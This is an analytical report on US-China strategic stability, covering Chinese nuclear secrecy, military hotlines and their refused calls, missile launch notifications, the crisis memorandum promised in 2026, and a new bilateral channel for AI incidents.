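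China has suggested another way to make its word more credible. In May 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs told other members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that China's own proposal, apparently a no-first-use treaty, could answer American and European concerns about the "so-called 'credibility' of policies". Such a treaty would bind China legally, and breaking it would hurt it politically. But it wouldn't let anyone check what Chinese commanders plan to do, so it wouldn't meet Mulvane's objection.

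### The white paper's passage on transparency

In its November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office says nuclear transparency should contribute to strategic mutual trust, take full account of each country's security environment and interests, and be voluntary, with each country acting according to its own circumstances. The government considers openness about "intentions and policies" most useful in practice in the current international situation. It describes its peaceful development, its strategy of self-defence and its no-first-use pledge as the most practical measure of transparency.

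The government then lists what it has published since 1995: two earlier white papers on arms control, ten on national defence, and six reports on how it carries out the NPT. It separately mentions missile launch notices as confidence-building measures. It claims its nuclear policy is the most "stable, consistent and predictable" of any nuclear-weapon state's. It does not promise to publish the size of its arsenal.

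In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) works from the Chinese text and reads the passage as a refusal to disclose more about capabilities and locations. That seems right, but the government does not permanently rule out such disclosure, because it ties its preference for disclosing intentions and policies to "the current international security situation".

China has made similar statements to other NPT members. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs insisted in its *Statement on Strengthening the Review Process Specific Issues* (2025) that transparency and reporting cannot replace disarmament by the countries with the largest arsenals. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, the ministry said that no set of transparency measures suits everyone and that nuclear-weapon states should explore them without compromising their security. It also argued that countries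 hosting another state's nuclear weapons have a duty to be transparent too. This is a fair complaint about NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements, but it is irrelevant to China's own silence.

China does accept some standard reporting. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China's report to the 2026 conference followed a common framework that the five recognised nuclear powers agreed in 2013. In March 2026 China also took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to a disused nuclear plant in Chongqing, which the government had abandoned when it was 85 per cent complete. China Daily presented the plant as proof of restraint and argued that genuine transparency depends more on policies than on sensitive data. The visit did China no military harm, but the diplomats learned nothing from it about the missiles China has now.

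The official position has hardly changed since China's report to the 2010 NPT conference, which also called for voluntary measures and "undiminished security for all". Beijing now uses the same argument to defend a much larger force, although it suits a very small one.

### What satellites can see

In 2013 Wu wrote that China's silos were invisible on Google Earth, though he acknowledged that American spy satellites might find them. Eight years later, analysts using commercial satellite images found the three silo fields in the desert. Nobody can hide construction on that scale, and Beijing probably did not expect to.

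Li had anticipated part of this. According to Wu's chapter, Li thought that high-resolution commercial images had made some kinds of concealment pointless, and that Chinese missiles would come to depend on geographical ambiguity (hiding where they are) instead of quantitative ambiguity (hiding how many there are). In his Brookings essay, Li goes further and says that quantitative ambiguity alone was "no longer sufficient" once American detection improved. China responded with mobile missiles on land and in submarines.

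This is an important concession from a Chinese scholar who takes the survival problem seriously. If mobility and concealment now protect the force, knowing its approximate size gives an attacker little help. Li says only that hiding its size is no longer enough, not that revealing it would be harmless.

Hiding the location of missiles is still worthwhile. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and Wu found no evidence that they destroyed a single launcher. He warns against concluding too much from this, because the United States watches China's missiles far more closely in peacetime than it watched Iraq's.

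Secrecy helps protect even missiles in silos. If only 100 of the 320 desert silos hold missiles, an attacker who knew which ones were loaded could aim two warheads at each with 200 warheads, rather than the 640 needed to target every silo that way. Telling Washington how many silos were loaded would change little, as long as China didn't reveal which ones.

Britain and France show that a small arsenal does not in itself require secrecy about numbers. Wu's chapter explains that both can publish their missile numbers without weakening deterrence because each keeps at least one very quiet submarine on patrol. Secrecy about numbers protects a force that an enemy could find and destroy, and small forces are often, but not always, vulnerable in this way. China may be moving towards the British and French position. Wu cites reports that its six missile submarines have begun continuous patrols. But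 by his account in 2013 these submarines were noisy, and Li writes that the United States has become better at detecting Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific.

Better surveillance makes secrecy more valuable but also harder to keep. Li reports that the United States is trying to develop ways to monitor mobile missiles from space, and faster computer analysis of the data would presumably help. In the illustration, when the attacker's success rate against located missiles rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the possible existence of 5 hidden missiles lowers the chance of a complete success by 41 percentage points instead of 6. But the same surveillance might find the 5, which would make the secret worthless. Surveillance has already found the silos, though it hasn't shown which are loaded. A Chinese planner who fears better tracking of mobile launchers has good reason to hide them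 more carefully, but also to build more of them in case hiding fails.

### Whether a larger China still needs secrecy

An arsenal of about 620 warheads is much closer to the table's 300-missile column than to its 20-missile one. Not all the warheads are on missiles that can reach the United States, and the illustration leaves out the possibility that a single strike on a base could destroy several missiles. But the chance of an attacker destroying the whole arsenal must still be far lower than in the 1980s, and keeping the total secret now does much less to reduce it.

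Some Chinese experts draw this conclusion themselves. In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, Wu (2025) describes a high level of secrecy as a tradition of Chinese arms control and argues that China's growing capabilities are straining this approach. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu also draws on the Cold War to show how openness about military modernisation can build confidence and prevent miscalculation. He wants Beijing to learn from that history while protecting its own interests.

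Rust (2025), in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, takes up Wu's idea and suggests that greater confidence in the arsenal could lead Beijing to move from secrecy to reassurance. This shift has not happened yet. Wu explains that the people responsible for China's nuclear weapons still worry about future American counterforce weapons and missile defences. A force that is safe now might not be safe in ten years, and a government cannot take back information it has released.

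The last point deserves more weight than Americans usually give it, but it applies mainly to facts that stay true, such as a tunnel's location or a guidance system's design. A stockpile figure goes out of date within a few years if the force is growing.

Rust also warns Americans who want China to be more open that an end to its secrecy could mean it was moving away from a defensive posture. The superpowers were open with each other partly because they had thousands of weapons, many of them ready to fire. If China no longer cared who knew the size of its arsenal, it might have many more missiles on alert.

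### Worst-case planning

American officials object that Chinese secrecy makes them assume the worst. Cheng finds that uncertainty about China's arsenal has led some of them to conclude that China has abandoned its no-first-use policy and wants nuclear parity with the United States. She considers both conclusions possible but not the most likely.

Kristensen and colleagues list what a forecaster has to guess: how many silos China will build and load, how many warheads each missile will carry, how many medium-range missiles, submarines and bombers will have nuclear roles, and how much fissile material China will produce. The desert silos would account for 100 warheads if 100 of them held missiles with one warhead each, but 960 if all 320 held missiles with three each. An American planner who must prepare for the second case will want many more weapons than one who can rule it out.

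A team at Georgetown University led by Phillip Karber suggested that China might have 3,000 warheads, and Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian general, put the number at 1,600 to 1,800. Wu answered these guesses in 2013 by calculating how many warheads China's fissile material could supply. Outside experts estimated that China had 1.8 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium and 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. At 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium per warhead, the plutonium would be enough for 450 warheads and the uranium for 640. Allowing for a large reserve of material, he estimated that China had roughly 200 to 300 warheads.

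Wu's calculation shows that outsiders can work out some limits on the size of a secret arsenal. It also shows a drawback of secrecy, since he had to rely on foreign estimates to defend his own country against an exaggeration that one official sentence could have answered. He acknowledges in his chapter that China's silence has led some foreign scholars to oppose further cuts in their own countries' arsenals.

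But Wu also thinks that worst-case assumptions can help to keep the peace. By the mid-1970s, for example, American and Soviet analysts believed that China could retaliate after an attack, because they assumed that any missile in the field would work. China had about 25 DF-3s, liquid-fueled missiles that needed many service trucks and took four hours to prepare. Its own leaders did not become confident that they could retaliate until about ten years later, when their missile troops had learned to launch without outside technical help. Wu argues that both sides had reason to be careful, since each overestimated the other's ability to retaliate and knew the weaknesses of its own.

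This is the best historical evidence for the value of ambiguity, although it rests on what analysts wrote and not on any decision to attack that China's secrecy prevented. It also concerns only crisis stability, which is half of strategic stability in the narrow sense. An enemy who overestimates China's force is less likely to attack it in a crisis, but will also build more weapons in peacetime, which weakens arms-race stability. This did China little harm in the 1970s, when the superpowers were building mainly against each other. Washington now plans against China directly, and Wu himself reports that American strategists are discussing more warheads to target the new silos. They would probably want some of these warheads anyway, because they can see the silos, but they cannot see how many missiles are inside.

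Some Chinese scholars doubt that openness would earn China any credit. Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng, cited in Wu's chapter, argue that the United States demands transparency partly because it expects China to refuse, and can then use the refusal to discredit China and justify containing it. Guo Rui compared Western media coverage in several countries and found that recognition of China's growing openness was correlated with a country's political friendliness towards China, not with how much China had disclosed. That may hold for the media, but military planners use information more practically, and a credible figure could let them rule out some of the worst cases even if they remained hostile.

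China's nuclear secrecy is also less unusual than its critics suggest. According to SIPRI, only three of the nine nuclear-armed states have ever declared the size of their stockpiles, and nuclear transparency has generally declined in recent years.

### Disclosures that reveal no targets

The argument for secrecy is weakest when it covers every kind of information, because some information, such as doctrine, does not give an enemy planner anything to target. Oliker, Stärk and colleagues (2023), in *Truth or Dare*, point out that nearly all states use both transparency and ambiguity to deter their enemies, and China does too. It has displayed missiles at military parades since 1984, and television commentators began naming them in 2009.

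In his chapter, Wu sorts disclosures by their likely effect on China's deterrent. Besides exact numbers and locations, he would keep secret the precise range and accuracy of missiles, which would help an enemy plan, and their trajectories and guidance systems, which an enemy could use to design countermeasures. He sees no harm in publishing the rough size of the arsenal, and thinks that naming missiles under development and announcing their flight tests would strengthen deterrence by showing other countries that China can retaliate.

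He therefore recommended a white paper on nuclear forces that would state the maximum number of warheads and name every type of nuclear weapon. It would also say that China had stopped producing fissile material for weapons and had no tactical nuclear weapons, and identify the missiles that had only conventional roles. Another scholar, Fan Jishe, suggested a paper explaining why China shows restraint and what might cause it to change its policy. Neither proposal would show an attacker where the weapons are.

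Much of China's secrecy seems to come from habit. Wu describes rules from the tense early decades of the People's Republic that have outlived their purpose. When he wrote, no map showed the headquarters of the missile force, although the American defence secretary and other senior foreigners had visited it. Officials can classify a document easily but have no regular procedure for declassifying it. Yang Chengjun, a Chinese military expert, blames excessive secrecy on a lack of confidence. Secrecy of this kind has little to do with whether missiles would survive an attack, and China could reform it without any concession from Washington.

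Stronger countries sometimes resist transparency too. During negotiations on the treaties banning chemical weapons and nuclear tests, the United States pressed for on-site inspections while China was cautious. Afterwards, according to Wu, the US Senate attached restrictions to inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, while the Chinese government and Chinese companies welcomed inspectors. The two countries should not have reversed their positions if transparency always favoured the strong. Governments of every kind seem to prefer transparency when it puts someone else's secrets at risk rather than their own.

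China would find Wu's recommendations harder to follow today. He suggested announcing a limit of 300 or 500 warheads, and the estimated stockpile has since passed both figures. If Beijing had published either limit in 2016, it would have had to keep its force smaller or explain publicly why it had changed its mind. A government that plans to expand therefore has a reason to stay silent no matter how well its missiles are protected, and Zhang and Zhao both date China's shift towards a larger force to 2015–16.

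## Hotlines, notifications and rules of behaviour

Hotlines and rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea reveal nothing about how many missiles a country has or where it hides them, so the argument for secrecy hardly applies to them. China has agreed to several such measures with the United States since 1998. But its officials have often declined American calls during crises, and foreign observers report suspicion in Beijing that the measures mostly help American forces operate near China.

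### The agreements

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes most of the agreements in the table below. Kevin Chen's 2023 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the space line, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command describes the staff dialogue.

| Year | Agreement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Regular talks between the armed forces on safety at sea and in the air |
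| 1998 | Presidential link | A secure telephone line between the two leaders |
| 2008 | Defence telephone link | A line between the defence ministries, with video since 2015 |
| 2014 | Memorandum on major military activities | Notices to each other about such activities |
| 2014 | Memorandum on rules of behaviour | Safe conduct when ships and aircraft meet |
| 2015 | Space line | Warnings about events in orbit, such as possible satellite collisions |
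| 2016 | Cybercrime hotline | Contact about cybercrime and related issues |
| 2017 | Joint staff dialogue | Direct contact between senior staff officers |
| 2020 | Crisis communications working group | Talks about how to communicate in a crisis |

The two 2014 memoranda are not binding. Under the first, each side tells the other about major military activities and can use the defence telephone link to do so. The second covers matters such as keeping a safe distance.

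Many of these agreements followed a dispute. The presidential link grew out of negotiations that began after the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996. The two sides agreed on the defence link in February 2008, after a year in which China had tested an anti-satellite missile and refused to let US Navy ships into Hong Kong ahead of a storm. The 2014 memoranda came after Washington indicted Chinese hackers with alleged links to the military, and the 2020 working group followed the closure of China's consulate in Houston. Freeman and McFarland conclude that Beijing values the negotiations as a way to repair relations. They warn Americans not to infer that Beijing wants fast communication in the next crisis.

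Washington and Moscow also set up their hotline after a crisis, so the timing alone is weak evidence. But they later used it when tensions were high, and China has mostly not used its hotlines at such times.

### Seat belts for speeders

The objection known as "seat belts for speeders" compares American ships and aircraft near China to a speeding driver, and hotlines and rules of behaviour to a seat belt. In this analogy, the seat belt may make the driver feel safe enough to go faster, when he should slow down.

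This combines two claims. The first is that if the measures make American operations near China less risky, Washington will carry out more of them or bolder ones. The second is that if China agrees on how American warships should behave off its coast, it seems to accept their right to be there. The second claim could be true even if the United States sent no extra ships.

Zhang Tuosheng, a Chinese specialist on crisis management, comes close to the encouragement claim. In *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management* (Zhang Tuosheng, 2025), he writes that China cannot accept the American approach of "first creating a crisis or risk and then demanding crisis management". His example is the August 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. He is complaining about who caused the crisis, though, and does not claim that Washington creates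 more crises because it expects help in managing them.

China's then defence minister, Li Shangfu, came closer to the legitimacy claim in June 2023 at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore. Asked about dangerous encounters, he said the best way to prevent them was for foreign warships and fighter jets to stay away from other countries' territory. On this view, their presence is the problem, and rules for how they behave would not solve it. Li did not say that agreeing to rules would make their presence legitimate. Foreign observers add that step, and Chen is cautious about it in his RSIS commentary, where he writes that Chinese leaders "may" see security dialogue as an unacceptable endorsement of the status quo.

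The objection also reflects a disagreement about what crisis management is for. Zhang Tuosheng wants the two governments to agree on a definition of crisis management that covers both preventing crises and controlling escalation, and that treats prevention as more important. Americans tend to concentrate on what happens after a crisis has begun. *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a Quincy Institute manual for American officials drawing on more than 15 years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese participants, lists this difference as one reason neither country has adequate measures in place.

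### Whether the measures encourage American operations

The obvious American reply is that the United States takes these risks with or without a hotline. American aircraft have flown reconnaissance missions along China's coast since the early Cold War. In April 2001, seven years before the two countries set up a defence hotline and thirteen years before they agreed on rules of behaviour, an American EP-3 collided with a Chinese fighter, and the Chinese pilot died. The flights resumed within weeks despite the fatal collision, so the lack of a hotline is unlikely to stop them.

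This reply shows that the United States can operate near China without the measures, but it leaves open whether they lead to somewhat more operations. A proper test would compare the number of flights and patrols before 2014, after 2014, and in the months after August 2022, when China cut off much of the military contact.

Even if the measures encourage the Americans, the risk of war could still fall. If American aircraft fly 1,000 missions a year near China, one mission in 1,000 leads to a dangerous incident, and one incident in 20 leads to fighting, then fighting would break out once every 20 years on average. Better communication might halve the chance that an incident leads to fighting, to one in 40.

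| Missions a year | Chance that an incident leads to fighting | Expected clashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 40 | 0.025 |
| 1,200 | 1 in 40 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 40 | 0.05 |

The United States would have to double its missions to cancel the benefit. If it flew 200 more, the risk would still be 40 per cent lower than before. Washington would call that a success because the risk had fallen, but Beijing might not, because it objects to the missions themselves and there would be 200 more of them gathering intelligence off its coast.

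A stronger version of the objection is that, under rules about safe distances, China would give up a source of pressure while the American missions continued. China can make a mission more dangerous by sending fighters to fly close to the American aircraft, and this puts some pressure on Washington to fly less. Telling Beijing that the flights would happen anyway doesn't answer the objection, because it confirms that China would get nothing in return. The weakness of the Chinese position is that the pressure has achieved so little while putting both Chinese and American pilots at some risk.

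The comparison also assumes that both sides agree on which driver is speeding. To an American crew, it is the Chinese pilot who passes a few metres from the wing. Tong Zhao, interviewed by Mishra (2024) in *China*, says disagreement over what counts as risky military behaviour is a major reason for China's reluctance to engage. He suggests agreeing on general principles first and leaving operational details until later.

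### Whether the measures legitimise them

China has continued to object to American operations since agreeing to the rules of behaviour in 2014, which suggests that agreeing to them did not imply consent. In November 2025, the two militaries met in Hawaii under the maritime agreement. According to Fine Day Radio, the Chinese navy called the exchanges frank and constructive but also criticised US freedom-of-navigation operations. These voyages are meant to challenge maritime claims that Washington considers excessive. A year later the two sides met again in Shanghai and reviewed how each had carried out the rules of behaviour during the year (Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026)).

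China takes part in rules of behaviour and, at the same meetings, disputes the operations they cover. A non-binding memorandum on how two ships should pass each other does not settle whether one of them should be there.

Such agreements could still look bad for China. Regular meetings about encounters make the encounters look routine, and a government that tells its public that American warships are intruders may not want to be seen arranging their safe passage. This harm is real but hard to measure, and Beijing has evidently been willing to accept it. The legitimacy claim is a better reason for China to keep such agreements modest than to refuse them.

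### Calls that China took and calls it refused

In an early use of the presidential hotline, President Clinton asked President Jiang Zemin in 1998 to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. China has also received holiday greetings over the hotlines, according to Chen's RSIS commentary.

The first serious test came in May 1999, when American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Jiang refused Clinton's call for several days and suspended military contacts. After the 2001 collision, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. In 2016 a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone. Its crew acknowledged radio requests to return it, then ignored them, and neither government seems to have tried the defence telephone link.

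During Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could reach his Chinese counterpart. China then cancelled that year's maritime safety talks. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States, Austin tried to call the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, on the defence link, but Wei refused the call. Americans had understood the link to be for this kind of event. The Chinese defence ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. The Foreign Ministry said much the same about arms control talks in 2024.

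The calls that worked were made to reassure China about American intentions. In the autumn of 2020 Chinese leaders were worried that President Trump might start a military crisis before the American election, and Milley used the defence link to reassure his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, that this would not happen. Participants in Track 2 meetings had already told the Pentagon about the Chinese fears, and Freeman and McFarland give those participants part of the credit. Milley and Li spoke again for more than an hour in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and Milley told Li that the American government was stable and would not attack China.

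Freeman and McFarland think the difference is that in 2020 China believed American military action could be imminent, so it wanted to know what Washington intended. This fits Zhao's comment in the interview with Mishra that Beijing typically prefers private, direct contact with the other government when it is genuinely worried about further escalation.

The Belgrade case counts against the simpler explanation that China takes calls that bring good news, because Clinton was calling to express regret and Jiang still refused for days. Privacy may matter as much as fear. In 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023, Beijing was publicly blaming Washington, so taking a call early could have looked like backing down. Milley's calls were secret, and nobody in China was demanding that the government stand firm. Both successful calls combined fear with privacy, so the record cannot show whether fear or privacy made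 Li answer.

The seat-belt objection, that hotlines make American operations off China's coast safer, explains few of these refusals. It did not apply to the embassy, which was in Europe, or to the balloon, which was a Chinese craft over American territory. The objection fits China's doubts about rules of behaviour much better than its refusals to answer calls. Party hierarchy and crisis bargaining are more likely causes of those.

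The record is also less damning than it looks from the refused calls alone. Schelling's spiral of suspicion arises only when governments fear an attack, and Beijing does not seem to have expected one in 1999, 2001, 2016 or 2023. It did fear one in 2020, and it took the call. But a war scare over Taiwan would probably involve both fear of attack, which would make Chinese leaders more willing to talk, and public blame, which would make them less willing. Two good conversations between generals during an unusual period in American politics are not much evidence of what Chinese leaders would do in that situation.

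American officials could also misread a delay in answering. According to reports that Zhao cites, a call on the defence link goes first to a telecommunications directorate in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, rather than directly to the minister. The directorate then decides which military office should receive it. The Quincy Institute therefore advises Americans not to treat an unanswered early call as a hostile act.

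### A text line and a receipt

Several proposals are meant to work around the silence. Christian Ruhl, a specialist on global risks whom Freeman and McFarland cite, argues for a text-only hotline. It would be easier to protect from damage than a voice or video line, especially in wartime. It would also suit the Chinese system, in which no official wants to improvise a conversation with a foreigner. The original hotline between Washington and Moscow carried text for a similar reason, to give each side time to read a message carefully before replying.

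Ruhl proposes adding a way to acknowledge a message without answering it. A junior official in Beijing could confirm that a message had arrived, which would show Washington that the channel works without committing China to anything. In 2001, a receipt in the first hour would have made the next eleven hours without a reply much less worrying.

The drone incident of 2016 shows the limits of this idea. The Chinese crew acknowledged the American messages, but this made no difference to what they did next. An acknowledgement from Beijing would be more useful than one from a ship, since it would show that the message had reached the government. However, it would not have helped much in 2023, when Austin already knew that the Chinese had received his request for a call and Wei refused it. A text line could not overcome a refusal like this, but it might make refusals rarer, because reading an American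 message is a smaller step than speaking to an American minister, and a government can read it without anyone finding out.

Chen would instead keep the hotlines for real emergencies, so that Beijing comes to see a call as a sign that something is seriously wrong. The two Milley calls offer some support for this. But Washington and Beijing disagree about what counts as an emergency. The Chinese evidently did not share the American view that the balloon was one.

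Hotlines can also connect officials at lower levels. On the space line, American officers can warn their Chinese counterparts of an imminent satellite collision without going through the foreign ministry or the embassies. Zhao mentions proposals for similar lines between the headquarters of China's regional military commands and their foreign counterparts, such as one from the Southern Theater Command to US Indo-Pacific Command. These would be faster because messages could bypass the central party bureaucracy, but the party leadership may be wary of them for the same reason. Satellite warnings are also unusually easy to pass on, because a collision would harm both countries and the warning doesn't require anyone to accept blame.

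Some Chinese experts want the hotlines to work better too. Zhang Tuosheng writes that the high-level lines have apparently not been effective in crises. He recommends more frequent use, shorter delays before a call takes place, and above all calls before and during a crisis. This is close to what American officials ask for, but Zhang rejects crisis management on American terms, and his first topic for high-level communication is the three joint communiqués and opposition to Taiwan independence.

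### Missile launch notices

The Chinese objections are hard to apply to advance notice of missile tests. Such notice does not make it safer for American aircraft to fly near China or imply that they have a right to be there, and it reveals nothing about the size of China's arsenal. China already has a standing agreement of this kind with Russia, so it has accepted the idea in principle.

The two countries signed that agreement in October 2009. It commits each to notify the other of ballistic missile and space rocket launches. In December 2020 their defence ministers extended it for ten years.

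China has no agreement with the United States on giving notice of missile launches, although Washington proposed this at talks in November 2023. China did give a one-off notice before its test of 25 September 2024, when it fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. This was its first intercontinental missile test over the open ocean since 1980. The Pentagon welcomed the notice as a step in the right direction.

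China may have no standing agreement with Washington because it trusts the United States less than Russia, with which its relations are much better. Distrust does not explain why China gave notice in 2024, only two months after it suspended arms control talks.

Geography probably matters too. Russia and China share a long land border, and a missile tested by one may fly close enough to alarm the other. China normally fires its long-range test missiles into its own western deserts, where they don't threaten American territory. Americans could much more easily misread a missile heading out over the Pacific, and China gave notice of the one it fired there. If so, Beijing judges each launch by how likely it is to cause alarm, which is sensible but leaves the judgement entirely with Beijing.

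Chinese officers may also worry that giving notice of missile tests would help American intelligence. With a day's warning, the United States could move ships and aircraft into position to track the missile and study its warhead, then use the data to improve its interceptors. Notifying Russia is less of a concern because it isn't building defences against a Chinese attack on North America. The worry about American intelligence is a better reason to give short notice than to give none, since a country that fires a missile into the open ocean has to warn ships and aircraft to keep clear anyway. American planners would therefore learn the time and place even if China didn't notify them directly. As Wu argues, announcing tests might even strengthen China's deterrent.

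The remaining difference is that China can choose when to give an occasional notice and to whom, whereas under an agreement each omission would be a violation. Beijing can give notice when relations are improving and withhold it when it is angry, or notify some governments and not others, as it did in 2024.

The freedom to choose when to give notice has a drawback for both sides. If China always announced its tests under a standing agreement, a launch without notice would probably not be a test, and American officers would have reason to look harder at it. When notice is optional, giving it can still make a particular launch less alarming, but its absence doesn't help anyone tell whether an unannounced launch is a routine test or something worse.

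Under an agreement, Washington would therefore no longer depend on favours for information about Chinese tests, and China would get the same information about American ones. Zhang Tuosheng wants a mutual notification mechanism for ballistic missile launches on the agenda "at an early date". He also wants a joint statement on nuclear "failsafe" measures, which guard against accidental or unauthorised launches, and further agreement on no first use. He treats launch notices as something the two countries can discuss now, before their political disputes end. Judging by the arguments, launch notification is the American proposal that China would find easiest to accept.

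### The memorandum promised in September 2026

Military contacts between the two countries have stopped and started for years. They resumed in late 2023, but in November 2024 China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart, the first such breakdown in a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). A year later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the Chinese minister and announced that the two countries would set up military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate". Freeman and McFarland call announcements like this a ritual and expect little practical effect.

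The contacts that followed were at least regular. In December 2025, Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, told a Chinese general that the United States wanted a wider range of military communications. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*, these were meant to support "strategic stability" as well as to calm crises. In July 2026, Smith said at the Chinese embassy in Washington that the Pentagon was repairing a "once broken" channel and that communication was stronger than it had been in years. Ambassador Xie Feng welcomed the improvement there but listed four red lines for Washington: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system and its right to development (Robson, 2026).

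By 20 September, people familiar with the talks were saying that the two sides had been discussing better communication channels, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments announced that they would speed up work on military crisis communications. Their militaries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's news flash *Urgent* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The two governments' statements also announced the AI incident channel.

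The memorandum's title includes prevention, which Chinese experts consider the more important part of crisis management. If Beijing gets the terms it wants, the text may therefore cover conduct that causes crises, such as operations near China's coast, as well as telephone calls once a crisis has begun. That would make the memorandum harder to negotiate than another hotline.

Xi had said during the visit that the two militaries should talk regularly and improve their crisis mechanisms. On 10 October a reporter asked the Chinese defence ministry what would come of this. The spokesman, Chen Xi, promised in general terms to carry out what the leaders had agreed, and said better military relations would contribute to the "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". He did not give a date for the memorandum.

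The crisis communications working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The two sides, led by Cynthia Carras of the Pentagon and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly (Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026)). The Chinese defence ministry counted this as the group's fourth meeting since the two countries set it up in 2020, although the Pentagon calls the talks annual.

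China may not be responsible for the delay over the memorandum. On 15 November the Russian magazine *Profil* summarised a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the negotiations, and that the two sides were trying to finish before the leaders met in Shenzhen. The account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources. If it is right, Beijing is waiting for Washington to decide what it wants from a crisis channel, which reverses their usual roles.

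Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of strategic stability. The Chinese account, China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), covers trade, drugs, fraud, AI and Taiwan, but does not mention the memorandum. Beijing would be unlikely to leave out an agreement signed at a summit it hosted, so the memorandum was probably not ready.

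The older arrangements continued. While the leaders were in Shenzhen, naval and air officers from both countries were holding their maritime safety talks in Shanghai, and by 20 November they had agreed on the agenda for a working group meeting in 2027.

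## The US-China channel for AI incidents

The two governments announced the AI incident channel in September 2026, along with the promised military memorandum. The channel came out of trade talks, and the officials who negotiated it spend most of their time on tariffs and farm purchases.

### From trade talks to the summit

Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May. On the day of the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026). He added that such talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he said Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangements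 and then "roll those out to the world".

On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at the New York offices of JPMorgan Chase. Lonergan reports that American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would also notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump and Xi approved the plan later that week, during Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), called the New York session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The Geneva talks of May 2024 were not part of that mechanism.

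The Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026) links the proposal to a near miss at sea that CNN reported on 18 September. During the US war with Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear-related parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst found that the chatbot's claim was baseless.

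This case probably did not cause the proposal, since neither government has connected it with the channel and Bessent had been talking about AI arrangements with China since May. But it is an example of what the channel might miss. People believed a chatbot's wrong answer; no AI system had escaped anyone's control. It is hard to imagine Washington phoning Beijing about an intelligence report it still believed.

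### "Super Intelligence" and "AI"

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from both governments. The two texts differ in only a few words.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
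| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but neither the Chinese government nor Xinhua's English report did.

The difference is harmless if the White House simply means AI. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and an official who read the word that way could argue that an ordinary chatbot's mistake was not an "SI incident". The leaders do not seem to have settled this. After they met again in November, Trump said they had talked about superintelligence, but they did not discuss a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

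Both governments left out almost everything an official on duty would need to know, including what counts as an incident and whom to call. Neither mentioned armed forces or nuclear weapons. In the Chinese account of the September summit, Xi asked the two countries to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI and keep it under human control. The White House's passage on the dialogue and the channel contains neither request.

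### The November round

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep human judgement "firmly in command". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later the governments had still not announced a separate date for the next exchange.

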